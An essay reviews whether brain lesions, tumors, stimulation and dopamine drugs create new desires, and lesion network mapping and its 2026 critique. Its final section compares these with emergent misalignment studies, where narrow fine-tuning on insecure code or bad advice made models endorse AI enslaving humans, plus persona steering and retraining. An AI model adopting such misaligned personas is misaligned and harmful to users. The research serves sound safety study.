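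Some studies that seem to show persistence mostly followed patients who were still taking the drug. *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, 2024) found that 54 percent of 78 affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years, but doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19 percent. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* found that 8 of 28 patients had got worse after a median of about 16 months, and only one patient had stopped the agonist completely between the two interviews.

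In *Long term follow-up of Parkinson's disease patients with impulse control disorders* (2010), 16 of 22 patients had recovered after an average of 43 months. Their doctors had generally lowered the agonist dose, but many patients were also taking antipsychotics or antidepressants. The six who hadn't recovered had been on higher doses when their disorder began.

A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that most of these behaviors were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in people still taking them. Some people probably stopped because of the behavior, which should have made it more common among them, so the difference suggests that stopping helps. The evidence is still limited. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, knew of only four earlier reports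 on how often the behaviors go away.

### How a temporary disturbance could leave a habit

A patient who has gambled every night for two years while taking a drug has learned things that remain after he stops taking it, including an inflated estimate of what a bet is worth. The sound of a slot machine or an empty evening may now set off the urge by itself. He may also have friends who gamble and debts he hopes to pay off by winning. A desire that began as a drug effect could in this way become as much his own as any other.

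If habit is responsible, the behavior should last longest in patients who repeated it most often, whatever their dose. It should also be strongest in the settings where they used to do it, and fade as they practice resisting it. A lasting change in the brain's dopamine system should depend more on dose and duration, and should make new temptations attractive too. The six patients who didn't recover had taken higher doses, which could fit either explanation, because patients on higher doses probably also gambled, ate or sought sex more.

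Repeating a behavior for years doesn't always leave a lasting habit. *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* describes a 16-year-old boy whose behavior had been getting worse for nine years and had become violent. The worst of it ended within hours of an operation to remove a small tumor from his left frontal lobe, and he was still doing well a year later. The surgeons also cut a nearby bundle of nerve fibers, which is itself a treatment for some psychiatric disorders, so removing the tumor may not fully explain his recovery.

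### Selection and coincidence

The report on the boy is one of a handful that describe such a sudden cure, according to the report itself. A surgeon who removes a frontal tumor and sees no change in the patient's behavior has little to publish. We therefore can't use the reversals in journals to work out how often removing a tumor ends a troubling behavior.

We also can't learn from these cases how often damage leads to a new desire. Joyal's 64 cases include one from a textbook published in 1886, so they span about 135 years. In that time, millions of people must have had strokes, head injuries and tumors in the same parts of the brain. Doctors surely missed many cases, but most people with similar damage develop no new desire. Something else must matter, such as an earlier inclination, the exact position of the damage, or opportunity.

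Some of the cases may be coincidences. Joyal includes a man whose pedophilic behavior began 30 years after a head injury. If doctors accept a gap of 30 years, they can link almost any change in later life to an old injury.

Some cases will be coincidences, and a calculation with assumed figures shows how many to expect. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, and each year 1 in 10,000 of them, or 20,000 people, develops a startling new preoccupation for reasons unrelated to brain disease. If 1 in 5,000 adults is also found to have a brain tumor each year, about four of the 20,000 will have both in the same year by chance. Over 25 years that makes about 100 people, enough for a small literature even if the tumors had no effect on desire.

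Now suppose that 1 in 5 of these preoccupations would have faded around the time of surgery anyway, perhaps because the person was frightened or under arrest. That would produce 20 apparent cures. If 1 in 20 of those patients relapsed just as a tumor grew back, that would leave one patient, with a 1 in 5 chance of improving again after a second operation. We would therefore expect 0.2 coincidences as striking as the schoolteacher's in 25 years. The true number could be higher, because someone who improves when frightened once may well do so again, but repeated reversals are still much harder to explain by chance than a single one.

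Coincidence could also explain some of the disorders that appear in people taking agonists. Over five years, 52 percent of agonist users in Corvol's cohort who had no disorder at the start developed one, compared with 12 percent of people who had never taken an agonist. The 12 percent figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 30 percent. If it is right and the two groups were otherwise alike, nearly a quarter of the users' new disorders would have appeared without the drug. So a doctor can't be sure that the drug caused a particular patient's gambling.

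### Studies that could settle the matter

The best test of whether stimulation causes a desire would be to switch the stimulator on and off under blinded conditions, a test Mr. B. never had. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the stimulator was on in each of ten periods. If stimulation had no effect, the chance that the desire would be present in exactly the periods when the stimulator was on would be 1 in 1,024, however much the patient's mood varied for other reasons.

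Researchers have used hidden settings to study depression, and have tested patients' impulsivity in the laboratory with their stimulators on and off. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes the results of the impulsivity tests as mixed.

Drug trials could also hide the change of drug from patients. *Behavioural and trait changes in parkinsonian patients with impulse control disorder* describes a trial in which doctors replaced the agonist with levodopa in 50 patients and assessed them again after 12 weeks. The patients knew about the switch, so their expectations could have affected their answers.

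To learn whether a desire is new, researchers need to ask about it beforehand. This is nearly impossible with tumors, since nobody knows who will get one, but doctors plan epilepsy surgery, electrode implants and agonist treatment in advance. Researchers could interview patients and relatives separately about the patient's sexual interests, gambling and fantasies, and measure physical arousal in patients who agree. The interviewer should be independent of the medical team, so that patients can be frank. Corvol's team recorded who had an impulse control disorder at the start, but most participants had taken an agonist at some point, and those without a disorder may still have had the desire.

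For patients who already have a tumor, doctors could at least measure arousal before and after removing it, but good measures are hard to find. Scarpazza's panel considered a test that infers attitudes from reaction times, which might help show that pedophilic urges began late. It was supported by 69 percent of the specialists and 57 percent of a second group of raters, below the 75 percent required. Both groups supported questionnaires about sexual behavior for patients with certain brain diseases, such as dementia and Parkinson's.

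All 13 specialists also wanted someone to examine every person charged with sexual offenses against children in a given region. This would show how many of them have a brain disease, but not how often brain disease leads to a new desire. To learn that, researchers would have to follow unselected patients with brain damage, including those who never get into trouble. They have done this for impulse control disorders on dopamine drugs and for mania after subthalamic stimulation. A study of new sexual interests after frontal or temporal damage would have to be very large. If 1 patient in 1,000 developed one, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. People starting dopamine agonists would be much easier to study, because impulse control disorders are so common among them.

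## Does the place of the damage decide what is wanted?

Without large follow-up studies of people with brain damage, researchers have collected published cases of the same new behavior and checked whether the damage was in the same place. It was usually in different places. The patients who approached children had damage in the frontal lobes, the temporal lobes, the hypothalamus or the basal ganglia.

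Lesions in different places might still disturb the same network. If a region above the eyes and a region in the temporal lobe both connect to a third region, damage to either could disrupt the third and change the person in the same way. Lesion network mapping looks for such shared connections. Researchers have published about 200 studies using it since 2015, including maps for criminal behavior, spirituality and religious fundamentalism. In January 2026, critics argued that the method produces much the same map for almost any condition.

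### How the method works

Researchers first trace each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain, using the patient's scan or a picture from the published report.

Researchers then look up what the damaged spot is normally connected to, using scans of healthy volunteers rather than of the patient. There are often 1,000 volunteers, scanned while not doing a task. Two regions count as connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together, whether or not nerve fibers run directly between them. The strength of the connection is a correlation between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that one region tends to be less active when the other is more active.

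Each lesion now has its own map of connected regions. The researchers overlay the maps of all the patients and look for regions connected to most of the lesions, perhaps 75 percent. Finally, they compare these maps with maps for lesions that caused other symptoms. This specificity test is meant to exclude regions that would turn up for any lesion.

If the patients have filled in a questionnaire, researchers can use a variant of the method. For each place in the brain, they check whether patients whose lesions are more strongly connected to it have higher scores.

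### People who turned to crime

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, mapped the lesions of 17 people who began to commit crimes after brain damage. The lesions were in the medial prefrontal cortex (the inner surface of the frontal lobes), the orbitofrontal cortex and various parts of both temporal lobes. No region was damaged in all 17 patients, but all the lesions were connected to the same network. This pattern of connections differed from that of lesions causing four other syndromes. It also appeared in 23 other cases in which the crimes had probably begun after the damage.

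In healthy people, parts of this network are involved in moral judgment, valuing options and working out what others are thinking. The network did not include regions for cognitive control, which counts somewhat against the view that damage mainly weakens self-control. But most regions do several things, so we can't be sure what a patient has lost just from knowing what a region does in healthy people.

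*The origins of evil* describes a less clear pattern for the same 17 lesions. An analysis based on scans taken while people did tasks produced a network that included the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, but the maps for the individual lesions overlapped only weakly, by 29 percent at most.

An expert comment from the Science Media Centre pointed out that selective publication could also create some of the pattern. If doctors expect frontal damage to cause misconduct, they may be more likely to publish the case of an offender with a frontal tumor than one with damage elsewhere. The published lesions would then cluster in the frontal lobes even if lesions among all such offenders did not.

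Isaiah Kletenik, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, led a later study of the brain's white matter, the bundles of fibers that carry signals between regions. His team compared 17 people who had turned to crime after a lesion with 706 people whose lesions had caused other symptoms (Dolan 2025, *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior*). The lesion crossed the right uncinate fasciculus, the tract between the temporal and frontal lobes, in 71 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second. The team also searched 68 tracts without singling one out beforehand, and then all the connections in the brain. In both searches, the right uncinate had the strongest link to criminal behavior.

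### Men who approached children

Scarpazza and colleagues (2021) used lesion network mapping on 19 published cases of acquired pedophilia. Although the lesions were scattered, 95 percent were connected to one network. It included both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the right temporal lobe, and the posterior midline, an area toward the back of the brain where the two hemispheres face each other. Posterior midline regions help people understand what others are thinking.

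The exact location of the lesions was often uncertain. The researchers had the original scans for only two patients and published pictures for six. In seven cases they worked from a written description, sometimes with help from specialists. The remaining four patients had frontotemporal dementia, which doesn't leave a lesion with clear edges, so the researchers gave all four the same typical pattern of damage, and their maps were therefore bound to agree. The study also doesn't seem to have compared these lesions with ones that caused other symptoms.

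Scarpazza's team then looked for brain abnormalities in men whose pedophilia had no known neurological cause. They combined 20 experiments with 436 such men and 449 comparison subjects, and found no place where the results converged. They concluded that the acquired and ordinary forms are probably distinct disorders. That may be right, but they used a different method for each form. Abnormalities in the ordinary form had to be in nearly the same spot to count as a match, while lesions in the acquired form could be far apart as long as they shared connections, which is a much easier test to pass.

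They also go further than Costa and colleagues, arguing that impulse control and social understanding must both fail, and that this makes a hidden earlier desire less likely. But four of their own patients had intact moral or social understanding, and a man with a hidden desire could lose both abilities as easily as anyone else.

### Spirituality before and after brain surgery

In *The Spiritual Brain*, Urgesi, Aglioti and colleagues (2010) gave patients a questionnaire on self-transcendence, the spirituality trait that Pham's team also measured, before and after surgeons removed their tumors. The other studies have no measurement from before the damage. Psychologists consider self-transcendence a stable part of personality, and people who score high on it are also more likely to believe in miracles and extrasensory perception.

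Patients answered the second questionnaire only three to seven days after the operation, according to Weaver's *Brain surgery boosts spirituality*. Scores had risen in patients whose tumors were in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, but not in those with frontal tumors. Discover Magazine's *Damage to One Brain Region Can Boost "Transcendent" Feelings* adds that the parietal patients had scored higher than the frontal patients even before surgery.

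Both groups had just been through brain surgery, so relief at surviving it can't easily explain why only one group changed. Unlike the Virginia schoolteacher, who improved after surgery, the parietal patients already differed before surgery and differed even more in the same direction afterward, as we would expect if their tumors had damaged some parietal tissue and the surgeons had to remove more.

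But a score taken within a week of surgery can't show whether the change lasts. The parietal patients also coped better with bad news about their health, while the frontal patients were more bitter, so a difference in mood may explain part of the result. Someone can also feel more connected to the universe without wanting to pray, join a church or act on the feeling in any other way.

Two later studies used lesion network mapping on 88 of these surgical patients. Ferguson, Schaper and colleagues, in *A Neural Circuit for Spirituality and Religiosity*, also used a second sample of 105 veterans with head injuries. They found a circuit centered on the periaqueductal gray, a small region in the brainstem. Lesions that cause delusions or alien limb syndrome, in which a hand seems to move by itself, were also connected to this circuit.

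Healey, Sanchez-Gama and colleagues (2026), in *A network for self-transcendence derived from patients with brain lesions*, reanalyzed the same 88 patients and emphasized different regions. Their map resembled the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. They say that the posterior midline restrains transcendent experience, while the brainstem and the front of the midline promote it. The two analyses agree about the brainstem, but their main findings might seem to come from different patients.

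The posterior midline was also part of Scarpazza's network for acquired pedophilia. Damage connected to this area may disturb how people think about themselves and others, which can show up in very different ways. Or the area may simply tend to appear in maps of this kind.

Questionnaires from 88 people with tumors can't support a conclusion as broad as the one suggested in a press release in Religion News Service's *Scientists map the brain network behind self-transcendence* (2026), that the brain is organized partly around a capacity to "move beyond itself".

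### Religious fundamentalism

Ferguson, Asp and colleagues (2024), in *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions*, studied rigid religious belief rather than spiritual feeling. The samples were 106 male Vietnam veterans with combat injuries and 84 patients from rural Iowa with strokes, injuries or surgical resections, according to PsyPost's *New study links brain network damage to increased religious fundamentalism*. Lesions in people who scored higher for fundamentalism tended to be connected to the orbitofrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the lower parietal lobe, all in the right hemisphere. Maps from the two samples correlated at 0.82.

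These participants answered the questionnaire after their injuries, so the study can't show that any of them became more fundamentalist. The researchers also compared their map with maps for 21 other conditions and found that lesions linked to fundamentalism had connections similar to those of lesions linked to criminal behavior and to confabulation, in which people sincerely report memories of things that never happened. The study's own results therefore indicate that the network isn't specific to fundamentalism.

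### One table for every condition

The January 2026 critique was *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, by van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel became suspicious in December 2024, when he tried the method on psychosis and noticed that the published network looked like those for addiction and depression. He then kept finding the same map in papers on conditions as different as migraine and insomnia.

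His team's explanation is simple. Every study takes its connections from a table of how strongly each region of the healthy brain is connected to every other. A lesion selects the row for the damaged region, and the group map is the average of the selected rows. In matrix notation, the researchers compute

*M* × *C*

and add up the rows of the result. *M* records where each patient's lesion is, and *C* is the table of connections. Only *M* changes from one condition to another.

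Suppose the brain had only three regions. The first three rows of the table below give invented connection strengths. The next two give average maps for two invented conditions with ten patients each. Condition A has four frontal lesions, three temporal lesions and three in the insula. Condition B has three frontal lesions, four temporal lesions and three in the insula.

| | Connection to frontal region | Connection to temporal region | Connection to insula |
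|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal lesion | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Temporal lesion | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Insula lesion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average for condition A | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Average for condition B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| A minus B | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

Only three patients in each group had damage in the insula, but both average maps peak there because it is well connected to everything else. Two teams studying these conditions separately could each report an insula network. As researchers add more scattered lesions, any such map approaches the average of all the rows in the table, which here is 0.63, 0.63 and 0.80.

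Real brain maps have a thousand regions or more, but the same thing happens with few lesions. In simulations, maps from ten scattered lesions correlated with the table's overall pattern at more than 0.44, and maps from 20 to 25 lesions at more than 0.62. Many studies have about that many patients. Van den Heuvel's team also took lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps typically correlated with the real one at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how the researchers moved the lesions.

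They then re-analyzed 102 published maps. Some regions, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74 percent of them. Nine general features of the connection table explained an average of 93 percent of the variation in the maps they could test this way, and 79 percent for the variant that uses questionnaire scores.

This weakens several of the results on crime and religion. Finding that all 17 lesions connect to one network means little by itself, because an artificial lesion was connected to 64 percent of the brain on average by a common threshold. Scarpazza's study is especially open to this criticism because it seems to lack a comparison with other lesions. The resemblance between Healey's map and the default mode network is also less surprising, because more than 90 percent of simulated lesion maps correlated with at least one of the brain's standard networks.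 The correlation of 0.82 between the two fundamentalism maps is hard to interpret because both came from the same kind of table. The researchers' cross-validation between the two samples is a better test.

The critique doesn't apply to the study by Urgesi's team, which compared scores before and after surgery and didn't need a map of connections to show the difference between parietal and frontal patients. It also doesn't apply to Kletenik's first test, which checked only whether a lesion crossed a particular tract.

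### The reply from the method's users

Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, and Michael Fox, one of its developers, responded within weeks. According to *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), they argue that they already knew the maps overlapped and used specificity tests to deal with the overlap. They re-analyzed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. Siddiqi says van den Heuvel's team left out the specificity tests.

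In the last row of the invented table, subtracting one map from the other removes the peak in the insula and leaves a difference in the frontal and temporal regions, where the two groups of patients actually differed.

Van den Heuvel replied that more testing can't fix a method that takes every network from a single set of connections. In his paper, he argues that the specificity test mostly repeats the earlier test with a different baseline, because the maps of mixed lesions it uses for comparison approach the table's overall pattern. That seems too harsh, because changing the baseline removes the shared peak. His team's other evidence is more damaging. Of the 78 maps they tested, 70 did not differ significantly from maps made from random artificial lesions.

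Even a successful subtraction may show less than it seems to. In the example, A has one more frontal lesion than B and one fewer temporal lesion, and the final row is a tenth of the difference between the frontal and temporal rows. Counting the lesions would have given the same information. In the critics' simulations, sets of lesions often passed both the overlap and specificity tests even when they overlapped only slightly. Overlap between lesions does give information about location, but the network adds something only if it predicts symptoms better than the lesions' location does.

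Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, told The Transmitter that his lab tests this in new patients and often finds that the maps improve its predictions. He also recommends comparing patients with well-matched groups whose maps share the same general pattern. František Váša of King's College London cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's difficulties after a stroke, but he thinks the truth is somewhere between the two camps, because very similar maps may still differ in small ways that matter.

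Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, takes another middle position. In a March 2026 preprint, she and her colleagues found that maps based on symptom scores also converge for unrelated conditions. She thinks the shared map may be interesting in its own right. Van den Heuvel's team disagrees because their tests gave similar results when they used a table with scrambled connections. Since then, other researchers have proposed a version of the method with a stricter comparison against chance.

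Fox admits that his group never published a clear guide to its procedures, so a reader could easily have missed how important the specificity tests were. A researcher who copied only the first three steps would have produced a convincing picture that contained little information.

### What a scan can predict

When Darby's network was published, Fox said in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) that its predictive value was still unknown.

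Kletenik's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from damage to the right uncinate fasciculus. If 1 in 1,000 people with a brain lesion turns to crime because of it, and his percentages hold for everyone with a lesion, the rate would be about 1 in 200 among people whose lesion crosses the tract and about 1 in 3,000 among the rest. Even so, 199 of every 200 people with the damage would not turn to crime. Christopher Filley, who worked on the study, makes the same point without estimating a rate in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026). The point matters in practice because, by Filley's figures, lawyers introduced brain evidence in 12 percent of murder trials between 2014 and 2024.

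The kind of change is also hard to predict from damage to this tract. Lesions that cross it can lead to mania, confabulation, or Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The Madrid woman who bought a rosary had fewer traceable fibers in the same tract on the same side. Filley's offenders had committed crimes including murder, assault and rape.

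People with similar brain damage can behave quite differently. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* describes one group of 47 patients whose lesions had similar connections to the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes. Twenty-five had committed crimes, and 22 had no reported criminal behavior. Location does seem to matter, since this group included 25 of the study's 30 offenders. But a doctor who knew only that an aggressive patient belonged to this group could guess whether he had broken the law only slightly better than chance.

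The evidence that location matters is better for broad kinds of change. *Mapping mania symptoms based on focal brain damage* compared 41 lesions associated with mania to 79 that were not, then checked the results in separate groups of 15 and 490 lesions. The contrast between parietal and frontal surgery suggests that location can affect whether someone feels more spiritual. Damage to the frontal lobes or their connections with the temporal lobes seems to make poor judgment and offending more likely. But these locations don't determine whether a manic patient will gamble or go shopping, or which God a newly spiritual patient will pray to.

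To learn whether the location of brain damage explains acquired pedophilia, researchers would need to compare the lesions in those cases with the lesions of men who became hypersexual after brain damage but pursued only adults. If the lesions were similar, their location could explain the loss of control or the stronger sex drive, but not the interest in children. Scarpazza's team didn't make this comparison, and the 1986 series that came closest was too small to answer the question.

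## Do small changes to artificial learners produce new motives in the same way?

Doctors can't choose where a tumor grows, and they rarely know what the patient wanted before it appeared. But researchers who study artificial neural networks can change a known part of a network by a known amount, keep an unaltered copy, and put the same question to both versions thousands of times. In the past two years they have found that training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior far more broadly than anyone intended. They disagree about why, and several of their explanations resemble those proposed for the patients' new desires.

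### Six thousand examples of bad code

A language model is a network that learns to continue text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of writing. They then adjust the weights so that the model answers like a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small set of examples.

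In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the researchers expected. But in response to unrelated questions, it also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or gave dangerous or illegal advice. On eight selected questions, a second model rated about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, or seriously harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.

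Control models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so the code alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suspect that the change depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, since putting a flaw in someone's program appears malicious unless they asked for it.

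Another comparison bears on the idea of a lost brake. Some models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and did so, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment when answering innocent questions. The insecure-code models did show it, yet they usually still refused openly harmful requests. The new behavior can therefore appear while a model's most obvious restraint is largely intact, and losing that restraint doesn't necessarily produce it. No one has been able to separate lost restraint from new behavior this cleanly in a patient.

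The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. Both GPT models are old as of late 2026, but the trend gives no reason to expect stronger models not to show it. Training on code isn't required either, since fine-tuning on number sequences with unpleasant associations, such as 666, also produced the effect, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

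### Raising and lowering a pattern inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, and these make up the model's internal activity. The researchers trained a second network to break this activity down into about 2.1 million recurring patterns. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and picked out 1,000 patterns that had become more active. They then tested these patterns by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

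In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), one pattern controlled the misbehavior better than any other. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" pattern. In ordinary text, it was most active during quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime German airmen laughing about an attack on a crowd. Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers. Lowering it suppressed them almost completely in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but only partly in models fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

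Mr. B. never had this kind of switching test with his stimulator. Nothing in the conversation reveals that anyone is steering the model, so expectation can't explain the result. The researchers could also repeat the test as often as they liked.

Steering is crude, though. At strengths high enough to cause misbehavior, some answers became incoherent or stopped abruptly, so Wang and colleagues had to limit the strength to keep incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. Steering one pattern can also change others. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried an existing steering method on a small model, targeting one of ten human values at a time. Steering toward achievement also strengthened power and stimulation, which were not targets. When they edited only the few neurons most closely tied to a value, the effect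 spread less, and mostly to related values. If the brain stores wants in a similarly overlapping way, even a perfectly placed electrode might change several of them.

The internal change can also come before any visible misbehavior. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the persona pattern was already more active, but none of the test answers were misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared only once 25 to 75 percent of the examples were bad, depending on their subject. A patient's motives might likewise begin to shift well before he does anything his family would notice.

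OpenAI reports that retraining on 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned answers back to zero, although it had taken 6,000 bad examples to produce the misaligned model. (Patients often recover much more slowly after they stop taking a dopamine agonist.) Good medical advice worked nearly as well, leaving misaligned answers at 0.5 percent, but the model retrained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think that training in a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behavior and does less to undo what the model originally learned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their starting level after retraining.

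Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect and the cure are. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights alternately on bad and good financial advice. It became misaligned, recovered after about 40 good examples, and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and they conclude that length largely accounted for the rapid recovery. They also describe a trend toward recovery in the matched data, so it isn't clear how much length explains. OpenAI used a different model, and code instead of financial advice, so its result may not share this flaw, but someone should check.

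### Did the training create the villain or find it?

Wang and colleagues believe that the misaligned character existed before fine-tuning. During pretraining, a model has to predict the words of villains as well as doctors and programmers, so it learns patterns for many kinds of speaker. Imitating a villain makes a model more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the villain pattern, and the model starts to behave like a villain in other ways too. Some of their reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, referred to a "bad boy persona" in those steps.

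The blog post *Emergent Misalignment* compares the effect to a person in whom "an existing impulse lost its inhibition." Its best evidence is that a few bad examples in a prompt can trigger broad misbehavior without changing the model's weights. The post acknowledges that this happened reliably only when the model had no standing instructions, and that telling the model to prioritize safety reduced it significantly.

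Losing the restraint of safety training is a poor explanation for this effect. Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had only been pretrained and so had no safety training to lose. That result is a little uncertain, because the model answered everything in code and the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task. But Wang's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, and a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When the team used rewards instead of example answers, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may offer some protection.

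In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured both drift back toward the model's state before it became an assistant, which would fit a weakened restraint, and movement along the misaligned persona pattern in the same models. The drift was large, but only the movement along the persona pattern was specific to emergent misalignment. They don't claim that this settles the question for other models, but most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something rather than merely releasing it.

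The fact that the pattern already existed is not enough to show that the network already had the motive. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a network trained on much of the internet can represent almost any character. If that ability counts as a hidden motive, then every such network has almost every motive, and the term doesn't help explain why a particular network behaves as it does. Similarly, a faint, indiscriminate sexual responsiveness that most men share would be a very weak reason to say that a particular patient had been attracted to children all along.

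Others doubt that the fine-tuned model has taken on a coherent character. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models play various characters and fill in a questionnaire about moral values. After the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, their answers varied 55 percent more between characters, well outside the usual range for leading models, and their consistency in playing any single character fell by 65 percent. Fine-tuning on secure code had a much smaller effect. When they weren't playing a character, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave ratings bunched near the top of the scale, unlike ordinary models playing toxic characters.

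This sounds more like damage than a new personality. Part of it could be noise, since more erratic answers might increase both the differences between characters and the inconsistency within each one. A model could also both get worse at keeping characters apart and drift toward one of them, so the finding doesn't rule out Wang's explanation.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. They collected 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each question was from its activity on the training examples. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Changing the format but not the content, for example by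 turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

They argue that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere. When they instructed ordinary models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no relation to distance on average. But the models differed widely, and in one of the four, evil instructions produced a correlation of −0.66, practically the same as fine-tuning did. A persona could also be strongest in situations resembling the ones that trained it, just as a man who is ruthless at work may be only slightly ruthless at home.

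Their evidence against a single pattern behind every case is stronger. Patterns from models fine-tuned on medical and financial advice were similar, but those from insecure code were largely unrelated to them. In a model misaligned by medical advice, removing the model's own pattern reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code pattern raised them to 15.3 percent. The same outward behavior can evidently have different causes inside the network.

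These researchers can inspect every weight and know how the model behaved before the change, but they still disagree about what was already in it. Better scans and fuller histories would help neurologists a great deal, but they might not settle the same question about patients.

### How small is a small change?

An egg-sized tumor like the Virginia schoolteacher's takes up about 50 cubic centimeters, or roughly 4 percent of a 1,300-cubic-centimeter brain. Deep brain stimulation directly affects far less tissue. If the pulses reach a sphere six millimeters across, they directly affect about 0.1 cubic centimeters, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the brain. But the electrode can still have large effects, because the pulses travel along fibers to distant regions.

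Changes to a language model can be smaller still. Part of a layer's work is to multiply a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. Suppose the table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, which makes 25 million weights. The smallest kind of change that researchers commonly make, called a rank-one change, uses two lists of 5,000 numbers, *a* and *b*. With the change in place, the output is

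*Wx* + (*a* · *x*) *b*

*a* · *x* is a single number measuring how well the input matches *a*. The change therefore always adds the same pattern, *b*, but adds more of it for some inputs than for others. Specifying the change takes only 10,000 numbers, or 0.04 percent of 25 million, but it can affect everything the layer processes. Betley and colleagues note that a single change of this kind can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. In a model with 14 billion weights, 10,000 numbers would be one for every 1.4 million weights.

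Steering needs only *b*, which it adds at the same strength to every input, much as an electrode might deliver the same pulses whatever the patient is doing. With a rank-one change, the amount of *b* added depends on the input. If a medical question gives *a* · *x* = 2 and a question about music gives 0.3, the medical question receives almost seven times as much of *b*. This could produce the fading with distance that Li's team found, although fine-tuning usually changes many tables at once.

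A larger change doesn't always have a broader effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on the same insecure code several times, allowing a different amount of change each time. A rank-64 change combines 64 pairs of lists of numbers for each table of weights it alters.

| Size of the change | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
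| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt think that a small change to a model is too small to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a character that already tends to write such code. A larger change can teach the model the narrow skill without affecting the rest of its behavior.

This pattern may not be general. The first four figures come from one training run each, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such decline. The rank-64 models also fitted the training examples more closely than the rank-1 models, so part of the decline between them may be due to how much they learned. That can't explain the last row, because models fitted the examples less closely when all their weights were trained than they did with low-rank training. When the same researchers trained all the weights on bad medical advice,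 about 22 percent of the answers were misaligned.

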